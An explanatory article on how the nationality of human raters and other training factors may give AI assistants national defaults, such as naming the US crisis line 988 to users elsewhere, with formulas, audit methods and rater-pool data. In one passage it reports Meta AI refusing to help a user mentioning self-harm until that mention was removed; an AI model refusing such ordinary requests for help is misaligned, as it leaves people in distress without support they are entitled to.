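# How the nationality of human raters can shape the safety defaults of AI assistants

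## Background: how human ratings become a model's defaults

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are language models, programs that produce text, trained to answer questions and follow instructions. As part of that training, developers pay or recruit people, called raters, to read a model's answers and mark which ones are better or safer. The model is then trained towards the kind of answer the raters preferred. Raters know the emergency numbers, laws and customs of their own country, and their ratings could teach the assistant to answer as though every user lived there too. Researchers have documented assistants that assume one country's rules, and raters from different countries who judge safety differently. It is much harder to establish whether the raters' differences produce the assistants' assumptions, because the training process allows several other explanations.

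*Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, Hart's December 2025 report for the technology site The Verge, describes a small test. From London, Hart told several chatbots of struggling and having thoughts of self-harm, and asked for the number of a crisis line. Ash, an app that its maker Slingshot AI presents as designed for mental health, gave 988, the number of the US Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which was no use to someone in London. Slingshot told Hart that the result probably came from an earlier version of the app. On a later try, Ash gave 988 again, but with a pop-up that listed the right British services. Some other chatbots also pointed Hart to American lines, though ChatGPT and Gemini gave correct British ones at once. Ashleigh Golden, a clinical officer at a health technology company, told Hart that people in acute distress may not be able to troubleshoot a bad answer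 and may give up.

Ash's answer is an example of a jurisdictional default: the country or region whose laws, agencies, hotlines or norms an assistant assumes when the user has named none. The term follows *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026), which put questions about public rules and services to seven models after removing every hint of a country. An answer can carry a default without naming a country. For example, Wang and Suresh count a reply as American if it refers to the IRS, the US tax agency. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) includes a reply in which Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave a user who had mentioned no country a US telephone number for "the national Poison Help hotline".

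A model's default can vary with the language of the question. In Wang and Suresh's tests, questions in English tended to get American answers and questions in Chinese tended to get Chinese ones. A model can also avoid having a default by asking where the user lives, comparing several countries or keeping to general principles.

### What a rater's country could carry into a label

A rater's nationality could affect their judgment through the laws they know, the services they know, or how much risk they think is too much. These influences need to be considered separately because a developer would find and fix each one differently.

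Law is one example. Wang and Suresh cite a report from the 2026 tax season of accountants correcting AI-written advice that had applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. They also cite a guide to British employment disputes, which warns that general chatbots apply law from the wrong country and miss tribunal deadlines. These are anecdotes and don't show how often such errors occur, but a rater could miss them. A rater in Ohio comparing two answers about a dismissal in Leeds has no particular reason to notice that one gives the wrong deadline. The problem is more serious for safety labels, because raters may be judging whether a request is lawful at all. One rater may mark a refusal as the safer answer because the act is a crime in their country, while a rater somewhere it is legal sees an assistant refusing a harmless question.

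Services are simpler because each country's helplines are a matter of fact. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* lists Samaritans on 116 123 for the United Kingdom and Ireland, and Lifeline on 13 11 14 for Australia. The American number, 988, also works in Canada, which opened its own line on that number on November 30, 2023, according to the Government of Canada's *9-8-8* (2023). A chatbot with an American default therefore gives a Canadian in crisis a working number by luck. An American rater will recognize 988 and probably know that it works, but a rater in Melbourne may not recognize it or may think the model made it up.

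Thresholds are the least visible of the three, because two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, found a similar pattern in Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Wong gave the model the same case 30 times in each of six languages. The patient was a 38-year-old with worsening vision, morning nausea and a two-week headache that painkillers did not help. The average severity score was between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 in every language, but the advice differed. The model recommended the emergency room in 30% of the English runs and in none of the Japanese or Hindi runs, where it recommended a doctor's appointment.

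Wong proposes that the model infers a country from the language and then follows that country's medical customs. Two further runs support this. A sentence placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo cut the emergency-room rate from 30% to 6.7%, and a sentence placing the Japanese-speaking patient in the United States raised it from zero to 46.7%. But the inferred country can't explain all of the difference, because the rates still ranged from 40% in English to 96.7% in Chinese when Wong placed every patient in the United States. The experiment covers only one model and one set of symptoms, and it did not examine raters. It also has no doctors from the different countries for comparison, so it can't establish which threshold is right. The result matters here because the model's threshold for recommending the emergency room changed with the country while its assessment of the danger stayed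 the same.

If an answer gives the wrong hotline or the wrong law, a developer can correct it with a table of hotlines or, at more expense, with lawyers. There is no reference work for how cautious an answer should be, so if raters' nationality affects how cautious a model's answers are, nobody will catch it by checking those answers for errors.

### The training steps in order

An assistant starts as a base model, which the developer trains to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of it from the open internet. Human raters take no part in this stage, called pretraining. A base model can already complete a sentence about suicide helplines, and it tends to name the helpline that appeared most often in similar sentences in its training text.

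The developer next trains the model on supervised examples, which are prompts with sample answers written by people or generated by another model, so that it learns to answer in the same way. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared open models before and after each training step and found that these examples can easily have effects their makers didn't plan. The developers of Tülu 2, an open chat model, meant to train it on English, but about 13% of the examples were in other languages, and the model improved in most of the languages the researchers tested. A national skew can also enter at this step. In the models the researchers studied that build on the French company Mistral's base model, most of the gap in accuracy between American English and the English of India and Nigeria appeared during this training, before any preference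 tuning.

The developer then collects preference data. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one, or gives each answer a score. A dataset's rater pool is everyone whose judgments go into it.

Developers never have enough raters to judge every answer a model produces in training, so they train a reward model to score answers in the raters' place. The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. It learns to take a prompt and an answer and return a single number, which is higher for answers the raters would have preferred.

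The last step is preference tuning. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the assistant directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model. With either method, what the assistant learns about hotlines at this stage depends on which answers people picked.

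Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list three assumptions behind this procedure: that each rater has a preference about the answer, that the rating task captures it, and that pooling recovers the true signal when raters disagree. The third assumption can fail when the answer includes a crisis line. An American who picks the answer with 988 and a Briton who rejects it can both be right about the country they have in mind. Their disagreement reflects a difference between the countries rather than noise, so averaging their ratings produces a score that suits neither.

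### The formulas

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from the 1950s for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of zero means raters split evenly, a gap of 1 means they choose A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Conversely, if a share p of the raters chose A, the gap that best fits their choices is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

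The formula does not account for who chose between the answers. When American and Australian raters disagree about a pair of answers, the reward model fits a single difference in score to their combined choices, so that difference depends on how many raters of each nationality the developer hired.

A second formula describes the assistant after preference tuning. A policy, in this setting, is the set of probabilities that a model gives to its possible answers. The ideal tuned policy is

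tuned probability of an answer ∝ base probability of that answer × exp(r / β)

where the sign ∝ means "in proportion to" and r is the answer's reward. The "base" here is the model as it enters this step, so it has already seen the supervised examples. The formula is the exact solution to a trade-off in which training tries to raise the average reward but pays a penalty for moving the probabilities away from where they started. The number β sets the size of the penalty. A small β lets the reward model pull hard, and a large one keeps the assistant close to its old habits. Real training only approximates this solution. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write the same formula with β multiplying the reward, so their β is one divided by this one.

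The odds that the tuned assistant gives answer A over answer B equal its odds before tuning times exp((r_A − r_B) / β). Since exp(r_A − r_B) is the odds that a rater from the pool prefers A to B, the tuned odds are the old odds times the pool's odds raised to the power 1/β.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a user says they are in crisis but doesn't name a country. Answer A tells the user to call 988. Answer B gives an international directory of helplines and asks where the user is. Suppose also, with invented figures, that American raters prefer A 75% of the time, because it is short and concrete and they know the number works, while raters from elsewhere prefer A 35% of the time.

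In a pool that is 90% American, the share preferring A is 0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.35, which is 71%. The matching reward gap is ln(0.71 / 0.29), or +0.90. In a pool that is 5% American, the share is 0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.35, which is 37%, and the gap is −0.53. If the model starts preference tuning with no preference between the two answers and β is 0.5, its odds of giving A after tuning are the square of the pool's odds of preferring A. The assistant trained on the mostly American pool then names 988 about 86% of the time, and the assistant trained on the 5% American pool names it about 26% of the time.

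| | Pool 90% American | Pool 5% American |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who prefer the 988 answer | 71% | 37% |
| Reward gap | +0.90 | −0.53 |
| Tuned model names 988 (even base odds, β = 0.5) | 86% | 26% |
| The same with β = 1 | 71% | 37% |
| The same with β = 0.25 | 97% | 11% |
| Base odds of 4 to 1 for 988, β = 0.5 | 96% | 58% |

At β = 1, the assistant reproduces the split of opinion among its raters. Below 1, it exaggerates that split, so a response preferred by a modest majority of raters can become the one the assistant gives almost every time. This is one way a default could look much stronger than the opinion that produced it.

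The make-up of the pool matters only because the invented Americans and non-Americans disagree by 40 percentage points. Changing the American share from 5% to 90% is a shift of 85 points, and 40% of 85 gives the 34-point difference between 37% and 71%. If the two groups agreed, the developer would get the same reward model whatever the raters' nationalities. The explanation therefore applies to a real dataset only if most of its raters came from one country and raters from that country judge such answers differently from raters elsewhere.

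In the bottom row of the table, the model already favors 988 by four to one when preference tuning begins, perhaps because American pages dominate its training data. Although the rater pool is 95% non-American and its ratings push against 988, the assistant still names it 58% of the time. Someone testing that assistant from outside would find an American default and might well mistakenly attribute it to American raters.

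This mechanism could operate with crisis lines, but nobody has observed it doing so. The arithmetic assumes that the reward model fits its data perfectly and that tuning reaches the ideal solution. It also treats one pair of answers in isolation, whereas a real reward model generalizes from thousands of unrelated comparisons. A national preference in a reward model also doesn't always seem to carry over to the chat model tuned with it. Ryan and colleagues found that the reward model for Starling, an open chat model, on average rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States, but Starling itself did not appear to pick up the bias.

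### Other ways a national default could enter

Pretraining text can tilt a model before any rater sees an answer, and the tilt can carry over into the reward model. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Meta's Llama and on Google's Gemma ranked words about values differently even when the preference data and the training procedure were identical. Written guidelines can override the effect of raters' nationality, since Australians told to reward any answer with 988 in it will produce labels that look American. AI feedback, in which a model produces the preference labels instead of people, can pass on the labeling model's defaults. Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, another open chat model, all used labels from OpenAI's GPT-4. Product settings can also fix the country directly. The cofounder of Earkick, a mental health startup, told Hart that its web app would fall back on US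 crisis contacts when it had no location. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives ChatGPT's rule as 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and the directory findahelpline.com everywhere else.

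## Testing which country a deployed assistant assumes

A researcher has to show that an assistant has a jurisdictional default before asking where it comes from. To do this, the researcher runs an audit, asking questions whose correct answers differ from country to country, without naming a country, and recording whose rules appear in the answers. Outsiders can run one because it takes no knowledge of the training data or the rater pool. In one good example, Wang and Suresh put 60 prompts to seven models in English and Chinese, under three sets of instructions, and one person labeled all 2,520 answers by hand.

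### Writing and running the prompts

The auditor first needs topics on which countries' rules differ. Wang and Suresh drew theirs from collections of legal questions and international frameworks such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Their prompts cover topics including tax, employment, benefits, healthcare, courts and data protection. They removed every country name, statute, agency and local term, which left short phrases such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". A bilingual researcher wrote each phrase in both languages and checked that the two versions meant the same thing.

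Few people type phrases this bare into a chatbot. A real question about unemployment benefits often includes a city, a currency or an employer, any of which is a clue to the country. Removing these clues shows which country the model assumes by default. An auditor needs real questions to find out how often users encounter that default.

Wang and Suresh ran every prompt under three conditions, none of which named a country. In the first, they used no system prompt (the standing instruction a developer places before the user's message). In the second, they used the system prompt to tell the model to be a helpful assistant and to answer directly and concisely. In the third, they used it to tell the model to give only its single best answer. A model that normally compares several countries may still lean towards one of them, and requiring a single answer can reveal this.

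Four of the models came from American developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). The researchers ran Llama and the two Qwen models on their own machines. They reached the other four through an API, which lets software send requests to a model without going through the chat app.

The audit used one answer for each combination of model, prompt, language and condition, with output randomness set close to zero, so it can't show how much an answer would change on a second try. Anyone auditing a chat app, where users usually can't control the randomness, should repeat each prompt many times, as Wong did with the headache case.

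### Labeling the answers

Each answer gets one label for the country it assumes. Wang and Suresh used six: the United States, China, another single country or region, several countries, general principles, and no real answer. An answer that sets out both American and Chinese income tax brackets goes under "several countries". An answer that says most countries tax higher incomes at higher rates, without naming any, goes under "general principles".

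A single bilingual rater, working for the study and not for any model's training, labeled all the answers. The rater saw them in random order and didn't know which model had written them. But the language was still visible, so a rater who expected answers in Chinese to be about China could have read an ambiguous one that way.

To check for this sort of problem, a second person independently labeled 150 of the answers, spread evenly over the models, languages and conditions. The two gave the same label to 125 of them, or 83.3%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which allows for it:

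κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.78, which implies that chance alone would have produced matching labels about 24% of the time. When Wang and Suresh reduced the six labels to two, "one country" and "anything else", kappa was 0.72. The two figures imply that about 20 of the 25 disagreements were over whether an answer committed to one country. The raters seldom disagreed about which country it was. The audit's finding that English prompts bring American rules is therefore more reliable than its estimate of how often a model commits to one country.

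### What the seven models assumed

With no added instruction, American and Chinese models both avoided choosing a country in at least about 70% of their answers to English prompts, either comparing several countries or keeping to general principles. Answers to Chinese-language prompts more often gave a single country's rules, nearly always China's.

| Instruction | Models developed in | Prompt language | US | China | Other single country | Several countries | General |
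|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | US | English | 29.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| None | US | Chinese | 0.8% | 42.9% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 48.8% |
| None | China | English | 16.1% | 7.8% | 1.7% | 61.1% | 13.3% |
| None | China | Chinese | 1.1% | 61.7% | 0.6% | 18.9% | 17.8% |
| One answer only | US | English | 69.6% | 0.8% | 21.2% | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| One answer only | US | Chinese | 0.0% | 58.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 39.6% |
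| One answer only | China | English | 81.1% | 0.6% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| One answer only | China | Chinese | 5.6% | 46.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 47.2% |

When the models were instructed to give one answer, 74.5% of answers to English prompts across all seven models used a US framework, and 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts used a Chinese one. The "helpful assistant" instruction made much less difference.

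The 74.5% figure comes from an unusual instruction to give one answer, so it doesn't measure how often users ordinarily get American answers. With no instruction, the rate for English prompts was about 24%. The instruction doesn't always push a model towards a country, because a model can also follow it by giving one general answer. When the Chinese models answered Chinese prompts, the instruction cut the share of answers using Chinese rules from 61.7% to 46.1% and raised the share that kept to general principles from 17.8% to 47.2%.

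The developer's nationality mattered less than one might expect. Under the one-answer instruction, Chinese models used American rules for English prompts more often than American models did. Results also varied by model. Across all three conditions, GPT-5.4 gave an American answer to 25% of English prompts and Gemini 3 Flash to 54%.

### The language gap

Wang and Suresh sum up the effect of language with two subtractions:

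China gap = share of answers using Chinese rules when the prompt is in Chinese − the same share when it is in English

US gap = share of answers using US rules when the prompt is in English − the same share when it is in Chinese

For the American models with no added instruction, the China gap is 42.9 − 0.4, or 42.5 percentage points. A gap near zero means that the language of the prompt has little effect on how often the model assumes that country.

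Each percentage is based on 240 answers, 60 from each of four models, and could partly reflect the particular prompts and models in the study. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval around 42.5% would run from about 36% to 49%. The real uncertainty is larger because answers from the same model tend to be similar, as do different models' answers to the same prompt.

The researchers dealt with this by resampling whole models and whole prompts, a method called a cluster bootstrap. In each of 5,000 rounds, they drew models at random within each developer country and prompts at random within each topic, allowing repeats. They kept each English answer paired with its Chinese counterpart and recalculated the gap. The middle 95% of the results ran from 17.1 to 65.0, an interval almost four times as wide as the naive one.

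Even so, all twelve intervals (two gaps in two groups of models under three conditions) stayed above zero. The smallest gap was the US gap for Chinese models with no added instruction, at 15.0 points with an interval from 5.6 to 24.4. The largest was the same gap under the one-answer instruction, at 75.6 points. Leaving out any one model or topic didn't turn a gap negative, and both gaps were positive in each of the seven models. If language had no effect, a given gap would be positive in all seven about one time in 128, but that figure assumes the models are independent, and they learned from much of the same web text.

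The gap does not reveal a default that is equally strong in both languages. An assistant that gave American answers to every prompt in both languages would have a US gap of zero, so an auditor should report the shares as well as the gaps.

Wang and Suresh don't claim to know the cause. Their design can't separate the effects of pretraining text, human feedback, differences between the English and Chinese wording, and hidden instructions that a company adds for particular regions. But the same pattern appeared in the three models that the researchers ran themselves, and hidden instructions can't explain it there because no company was adding them.

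### Testing with real users' questions

*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) instead used 3,077 English questions that people had actually put to chatbots, on subjects where a bad answer could matter, such as health, money, law and personal safety. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite answered them with and without web search, and GPT-5.4 mini checked the answers for several faults, including US bias.

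The rubric for US bias has three steps. The judge first checks whether the question indicates a country, for example by mentioning a state, an American tax form or Britain's NHS. If it doesn't, the judge looks in the answer for signs that it assumes the US. These include US regulators presented as the authority, dollar amounts presented as universal, and American licenses, insurance schemes or employment law. Finally, the judge fails any answer that has such a sign but doesn't clearly warn that the information is American or that the user should check local rules. Answers that are true everywhere, such as most answers about biology, pass.

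By this measure, 9.13% of answers failed without web search and 13.13% failed with it. The averages conceal opposite movements:

| Share of answers failing for US bias | Factual questions, no search | Factual questions, with search | Analytical questions, no search | Analytical questions, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 14.2% | 9.1% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
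| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 9.5% | 20.6% |

Search lowered Gemini's failure rate, but it roughly doubled Claude's and raised GPT-5.4's. Ceron and colleagues report a significant effect only for Gemini, but they tested only whether search reduced failures, so they could not have detected an increase. Failures may have increased because English searches return many American pages, but they didn't investigate the cause.

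The larger doubt is whether the labels are reliable. Two of the researchers judged a sample of answers by hand to compare the AI judge with people. Their agreement with each other on US bias was low, with a kappa of 0.28 that rose only to 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements. On most of the other faults, the final kappa was near 0.8 or above. One of their examples helps explain why US bias was hard to agree on. A user asked for the easiest way to make the most money, and the answer suggested Craigslist, DoorDash and TaskRabbit. An American would know these names, but the rubric's list of warning signs covers regulators, laws and dollar amounts, not brands.

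The check on the AI judge used just 31 answers for this fault. The judge agreed with the human label on 83% of them, with a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.82. Ceron and colleagues don't give the underlying counts, but these figures fit a sample in which people found five failures and the judge flagged eight answers, four of them wrongly. If so, the judge wrongly failed about 15% of the sound answers, a higher rate than the 9.13% of all answers it failed in the main study. With so few answers, the true error rate could be much lower, but the check is too small to rule out that a large share of the failures in the main study were false alarms.

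The 9.13% and 74.5% figures can both be right because they have different denominators. Every prompt in Wang and Suresh's study depends on a country's rules. Only 247 of the 3,077 questions in Ceron and colleagues' study are about law, and many of the others, such as a request for foods high in protein, have the same answer everywhere. If a fifth of the questions depended on the country, to take an invented figure, then failing 9.13% of all answers would mean failing about 46% of the ones that could fail. The same difference affects the results for GPT-5.4, which gives the clearest comparison because both studies tested it. Wang and Suresh found American rules in 25% of its answers to English prompts, while Ceron and colleagues failed fewer than 5% of its answers without search.

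The studies also count different things. If an answer explains American unemployment insurance and clearly says that it applies only in the United States, Wang and Suresh count it as American, while Ceron and colleagues count it as a pass. A third of the answers used to calculate GPT-5.4's 25% came from the one-answer condition, which has no counterpart in the second study.

*LUCid* (2026), a study of how models tailor answers to their users, supports the general finding with a third set of questions. When models had no information about the user, most of their answers to questions that depended on location assumed a Western setting. They tended not to point out that the location was missing or ask for it.

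### Tests of crisis lines

A crisis line is much easier to check than a legal framework, because a tester only has to see whether the number works where the user is. Wojciech Pichowicz, Marek Kotas and Patryk Piotrowski in Poland published the largest test that recorded this in the journal *Scientific Reports* in 2025. They sent 29 chatbots a series of messages modeled on a standard scale for assessing suicide risk, starting with low mood and ending with an imminent attempt. According to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026), 24 of the chatbots were mental health products and five were general assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers judged 15 chatbots marginal, 14 inadequate and none adequate.

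Of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency help, 18 first gave a number for another country. *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, an account of the study from its authors' own institution, Wroclaw Medical University, adds that most of the numbers were American and that only just over half of the apps could give the right number after the user had told them the location. The failures after users gave their location are more worrying than the initial errors, because a chatbot that doesn't know where someone is can only guess or ask.

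In Hart's test for The Verge from London, the chatbots found suitable British services once Hart said where they were needed. Before that, Claude, DeepSeek and Character.AI all pointed to American helplines, though some added a few international numbers or asked for a location. So did the mental health apps Earkick and Therachat. Meta AI refused to answer until Hart took out the mention of self-harm, and then offered services in Florida. Meta blamed a technical fault, and when Hart tried again after the fix, the chatbot directed Hart to local help. xAI's Grok also declined to engage, but referred Hart to the International Association for Suicide Prevention.

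When Hart asked the chatbots directly, those from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could all tell where Hart was, but Anthropic's Claude had still given American crisis lines. An auditor therefore can't take a wrong number as proof that the product lacked the user's location, because the model may have had access to it and not used it.

Hart sent each service only one message, with a few retries, which is too few to estimate failure rates. The Polish figures are a better guide to how common the problem was in 2025, but they mostly describe small specialist apps and shouldn't be applied to ChatGPT or Gemini, which both passed Hart's test.

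GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 now have successors, and the chatbots in the two crisis tests have had a year or more of updates. The percentages in all these audits therefore describe older versions, and anyone would need to run the test again before quoting them as the behavior of a current assistant.

Some newer crisis tests cover later models, but they mainly measure other failures. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), which includes Claude Sonnet 5, presents four chatbots' replies to the same message from a simulated teenage girl. The message named no country. One reply listed 988 and 741741, an American text line, but the researchers flagged it for validating the girl's harmful beliefs about herself. The reply is evidence of an American default only if the chatbot had no other sign that the user was in the United States.

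Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports on research in which chatbots were good at recognizing distress but often didn't refer the user to any services. A low rate of foreign phone numbers in an audit might therefore only mean that the chatbot rarely offers help. The Polish team avoided this problem by reporting both how many chatbots suggested emergency help (23) and how many of those got the country wrong (18).

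### What can invalidate an audit

The most common mistake is to leave the country out of the prompt but reveal it in some other way. When Hart used a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from another country, ChatGPT and Gemini changed their crisis numbers to match. An auditor in Boston who gets 988 from ChatGPT therefore can't tell whether that number is its default or a response to their location. Saved memories and earlier conversations in the account can also reveal the location.

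For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) opened new accounts, turned off memory and chat history, and started each run in a clean browser profile. These precautions suit any audit of a chat app, though they warn that a company might still recognize a session by technical traces such as the browser's settings. They sent every request from the same network, which made sense for a study of general accuracy, but an audit of national defaults should send the same prompts from several countries. If the answers change, the product is using the location. If they assume an American user everywhere, the default has another source.

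Sending prompts through an API avoids some of these leaks but tests a different product. Chat apps add a hidden system prompt and often other safeguards, and either could contain a rule about hotlines. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' answers to 30 questions about suicide, each asked 100 times through the app and 100 times through the API. The models gave the information requested in 77.4% of API answers and 62.2% of app answers. For the most dangerous questions, they gave it in 24.8% of API answers and 4.6% of app answers.

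An auditor can't reliably reproduce an app's behavior by copying its system prompt into the API. Wang and colleagues tried this with versions of the prompts that had circulated publicly, and also varied the models' settings, without consistent success. Neither study recorded which country an answer assumed, so it is unknown how much the apps and the API differ in their national defaults. The percentages from Wang and Suresh apply most directly to software built on these models, and a claim about what ChatGPT users see requires a test of ChatGPT itself.

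Wording can also suggest a country. Wang and Suresh removed names and agencies from their prompts, but two of the English prompts use the American spelling "labor". Another refers to "antitrust", a term more common in American law than in British. A further prompt asks about value-added tax, which may push a model towards other countries because the United States has no such tax at the national level. The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. A model that answers them with mainland rules may be responding to the script as well as to the language.

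These clues are unlikely to explain gaps of 40 points or more in the American models, since most of the English prompts contain nothing so obvious. An auditor could easily test them, though, by rerunning the English prompts with British spelling and the Chinese ones in traditional characters and measuring how much the answers change. The auditor could also add a sentence that places the user in a named country, as Wong did in the medical test. If the English and Chinese answers then agree, the language was probably acting as a clue to location. If they still differ, something else in the wording or the model's training is causing the difference.

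The last risk is that an AI judge shares the default of the model it is judging. A judge that takes American institutions for granted may read a statement that bank deposits are insured up to $250,000 as a fact about banks in general. Wang and Suresh used human raters for this reason. Ceron and colleagues used an OpenAI model to judge answers that included some from OpenAI models, and GPT-5.4 had the lowest failure rate without search. That result could reflect a real difference between the models or failures that the judge overlooked.

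Cantor and colleagues checked their OpenAI judge for favoritism by having a model from the French company Mistral rejudge 250 of the same answers, and the two agreed on 97.2%. For national defaults, such agreement would be weaker evidence, because two judges trained on similar web pages could miss the same American assumptions and still agree on every answer. A better check is to plant answers whose country the auditor already knows. The auditor takes a general question about employment or healthcare, writes one answer that assumes American rules without saying so and others that do the same with British or Indian rules, and gives them all to the judge with a rubric that covers any country. If the judge flags the British and Indian assumptions more often than the American ones, it shares the bias, and its count of American defaults is too low.

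## Establishing who the raters were

An audit can show that an assistant has an American default, but not whether most of its raters were American. Developers publish little about their raters, and the best-known figures come from a survey that fewer than 20 people answered.

### The WEIRD critique

The suspicion that rater pools are too narrow draws on an older criticism of psychology. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) argued that behavioral scientists were making claims about all humans after studying mostly people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They cited a count of participants in leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, which found that 68% were from the United States and 96% were from Western industrialized countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population. In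 the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

A narrow sample does little harm if people everywhere respond alike, so Henrich and colleagues reviewed experiments that had compared populations. They found substantial differences in fairness, cooperation, moral reasoning and even vision, and WEIRD participants were often outliers. One visual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In the 1960s, researchers found that the strength of the illusion varied across a range of societies, most of them small-scale.

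Henrich and colleagues left personal values out of their review because researchers already expect those to differ between societies. They took no position on what caused the differences they found, and they expected people everywhere to have a great deal in common. They thought it reasonable to generalize from one population if there is good evidence that a trait varies little, or if the sample is near the middle of the human range.

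The review gives a reason to check whether Americans and Indians would rate a chatbot's answer differently, but it can't show that they would, because nobody in these experiments judged one. Checking is especially worthwhile for judgments about how cautious an answer should be, which may draw on moral reasoning. Psychological evidence isn't needed for hotlines and laws, because the correct answer differs between countries even if people think alike. The critique was also about claims to describe humanity in general. Whether a pool of raters is too narrow depends on who will use the assistant, and a developer whose users all live in the United States could reasonably hire only Americans.

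Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, applied the critique to language models by comparing their responses to psychological measures with human data from many countries. The models were outliers, and on cognitive tasks they most resembled people from WEIRD societies. The resemblance was weaker for populations less similar to those societies. The correlation was −0.70, which means that distance from WEIRD populations accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance. The study covered finished models and doesn't identify raters as the cause. Atari and colleagues point to the training text, which captures only part of the world's diversity.

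A less WEIRD model also isn't necessarily a better one. In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) compared five models' answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, with the values of WEIRD countries. They separately checked whether the answers conflicted with human rights principles. The second check is needed because an answer can match the majority view in a country and still deny rights to some of its residents.

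### The pools that developers have described

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors as raters through the freelance site Upwork and the data supplier Scale AI, and 19 of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with seven other nationalities at 5% each.

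These percentages fit 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. If the pool had exactly 40 people, 22 of them gave no nationality, and the American share could have been from about 8% (3 of 40) to 63% (25 of 40). The survey therefore shows that the pool wasn't exclusively American, but not which nationality was the largest.

Later writers have sometimes overstated what the survey shows. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that Filipinos and Bangladeshis make up 50% of all OpenAI's crowd workers. The figure seems to come from InstructGPT, a single project on which eight of the 18 people who answered the nationality question were Filipino or Bangladeshi. An earlier OpenAI pool had a different mix. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes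 raters of many nationalities who were "more likely to be White and American", although 30% of those who answered its survey were Filipino.

Lodoen and Orchard report that the raters for Anthropic, which makes Claude, were largely white, but that doesn't show which countries they lived in. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) lists two of Anthropic's 2022 datasets among its examples of geographically homogeneous datasets. This is more relevant to nationality, but it doesn't name the countries either.

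The preference labels for Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr came from GPT-4, so there are no human preference raters to identify. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, the fourth chat model that Ryan and colleagues studied, was trained on human preferences, but Meta kept the data private.

A much fuller breakdown exists for an open dataset that the chip company NVIDIA released in March 2025. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters, recruited through the suppliers Scale AI and Translated. The paper reports the raters' locations, which may differ from their nationalities.

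| Part of the dataset | Comparisons | Raters in the US | Largest other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 57.3% | UK 16.9%, Canada 10.8% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 58.9% | UK 17.0%, Canada 10.2% |
| Code | 8,857 | 25.3% | India 19.9%, Egypt 15.4% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 5.6% | China 12.9%, South Korea 7.1% |

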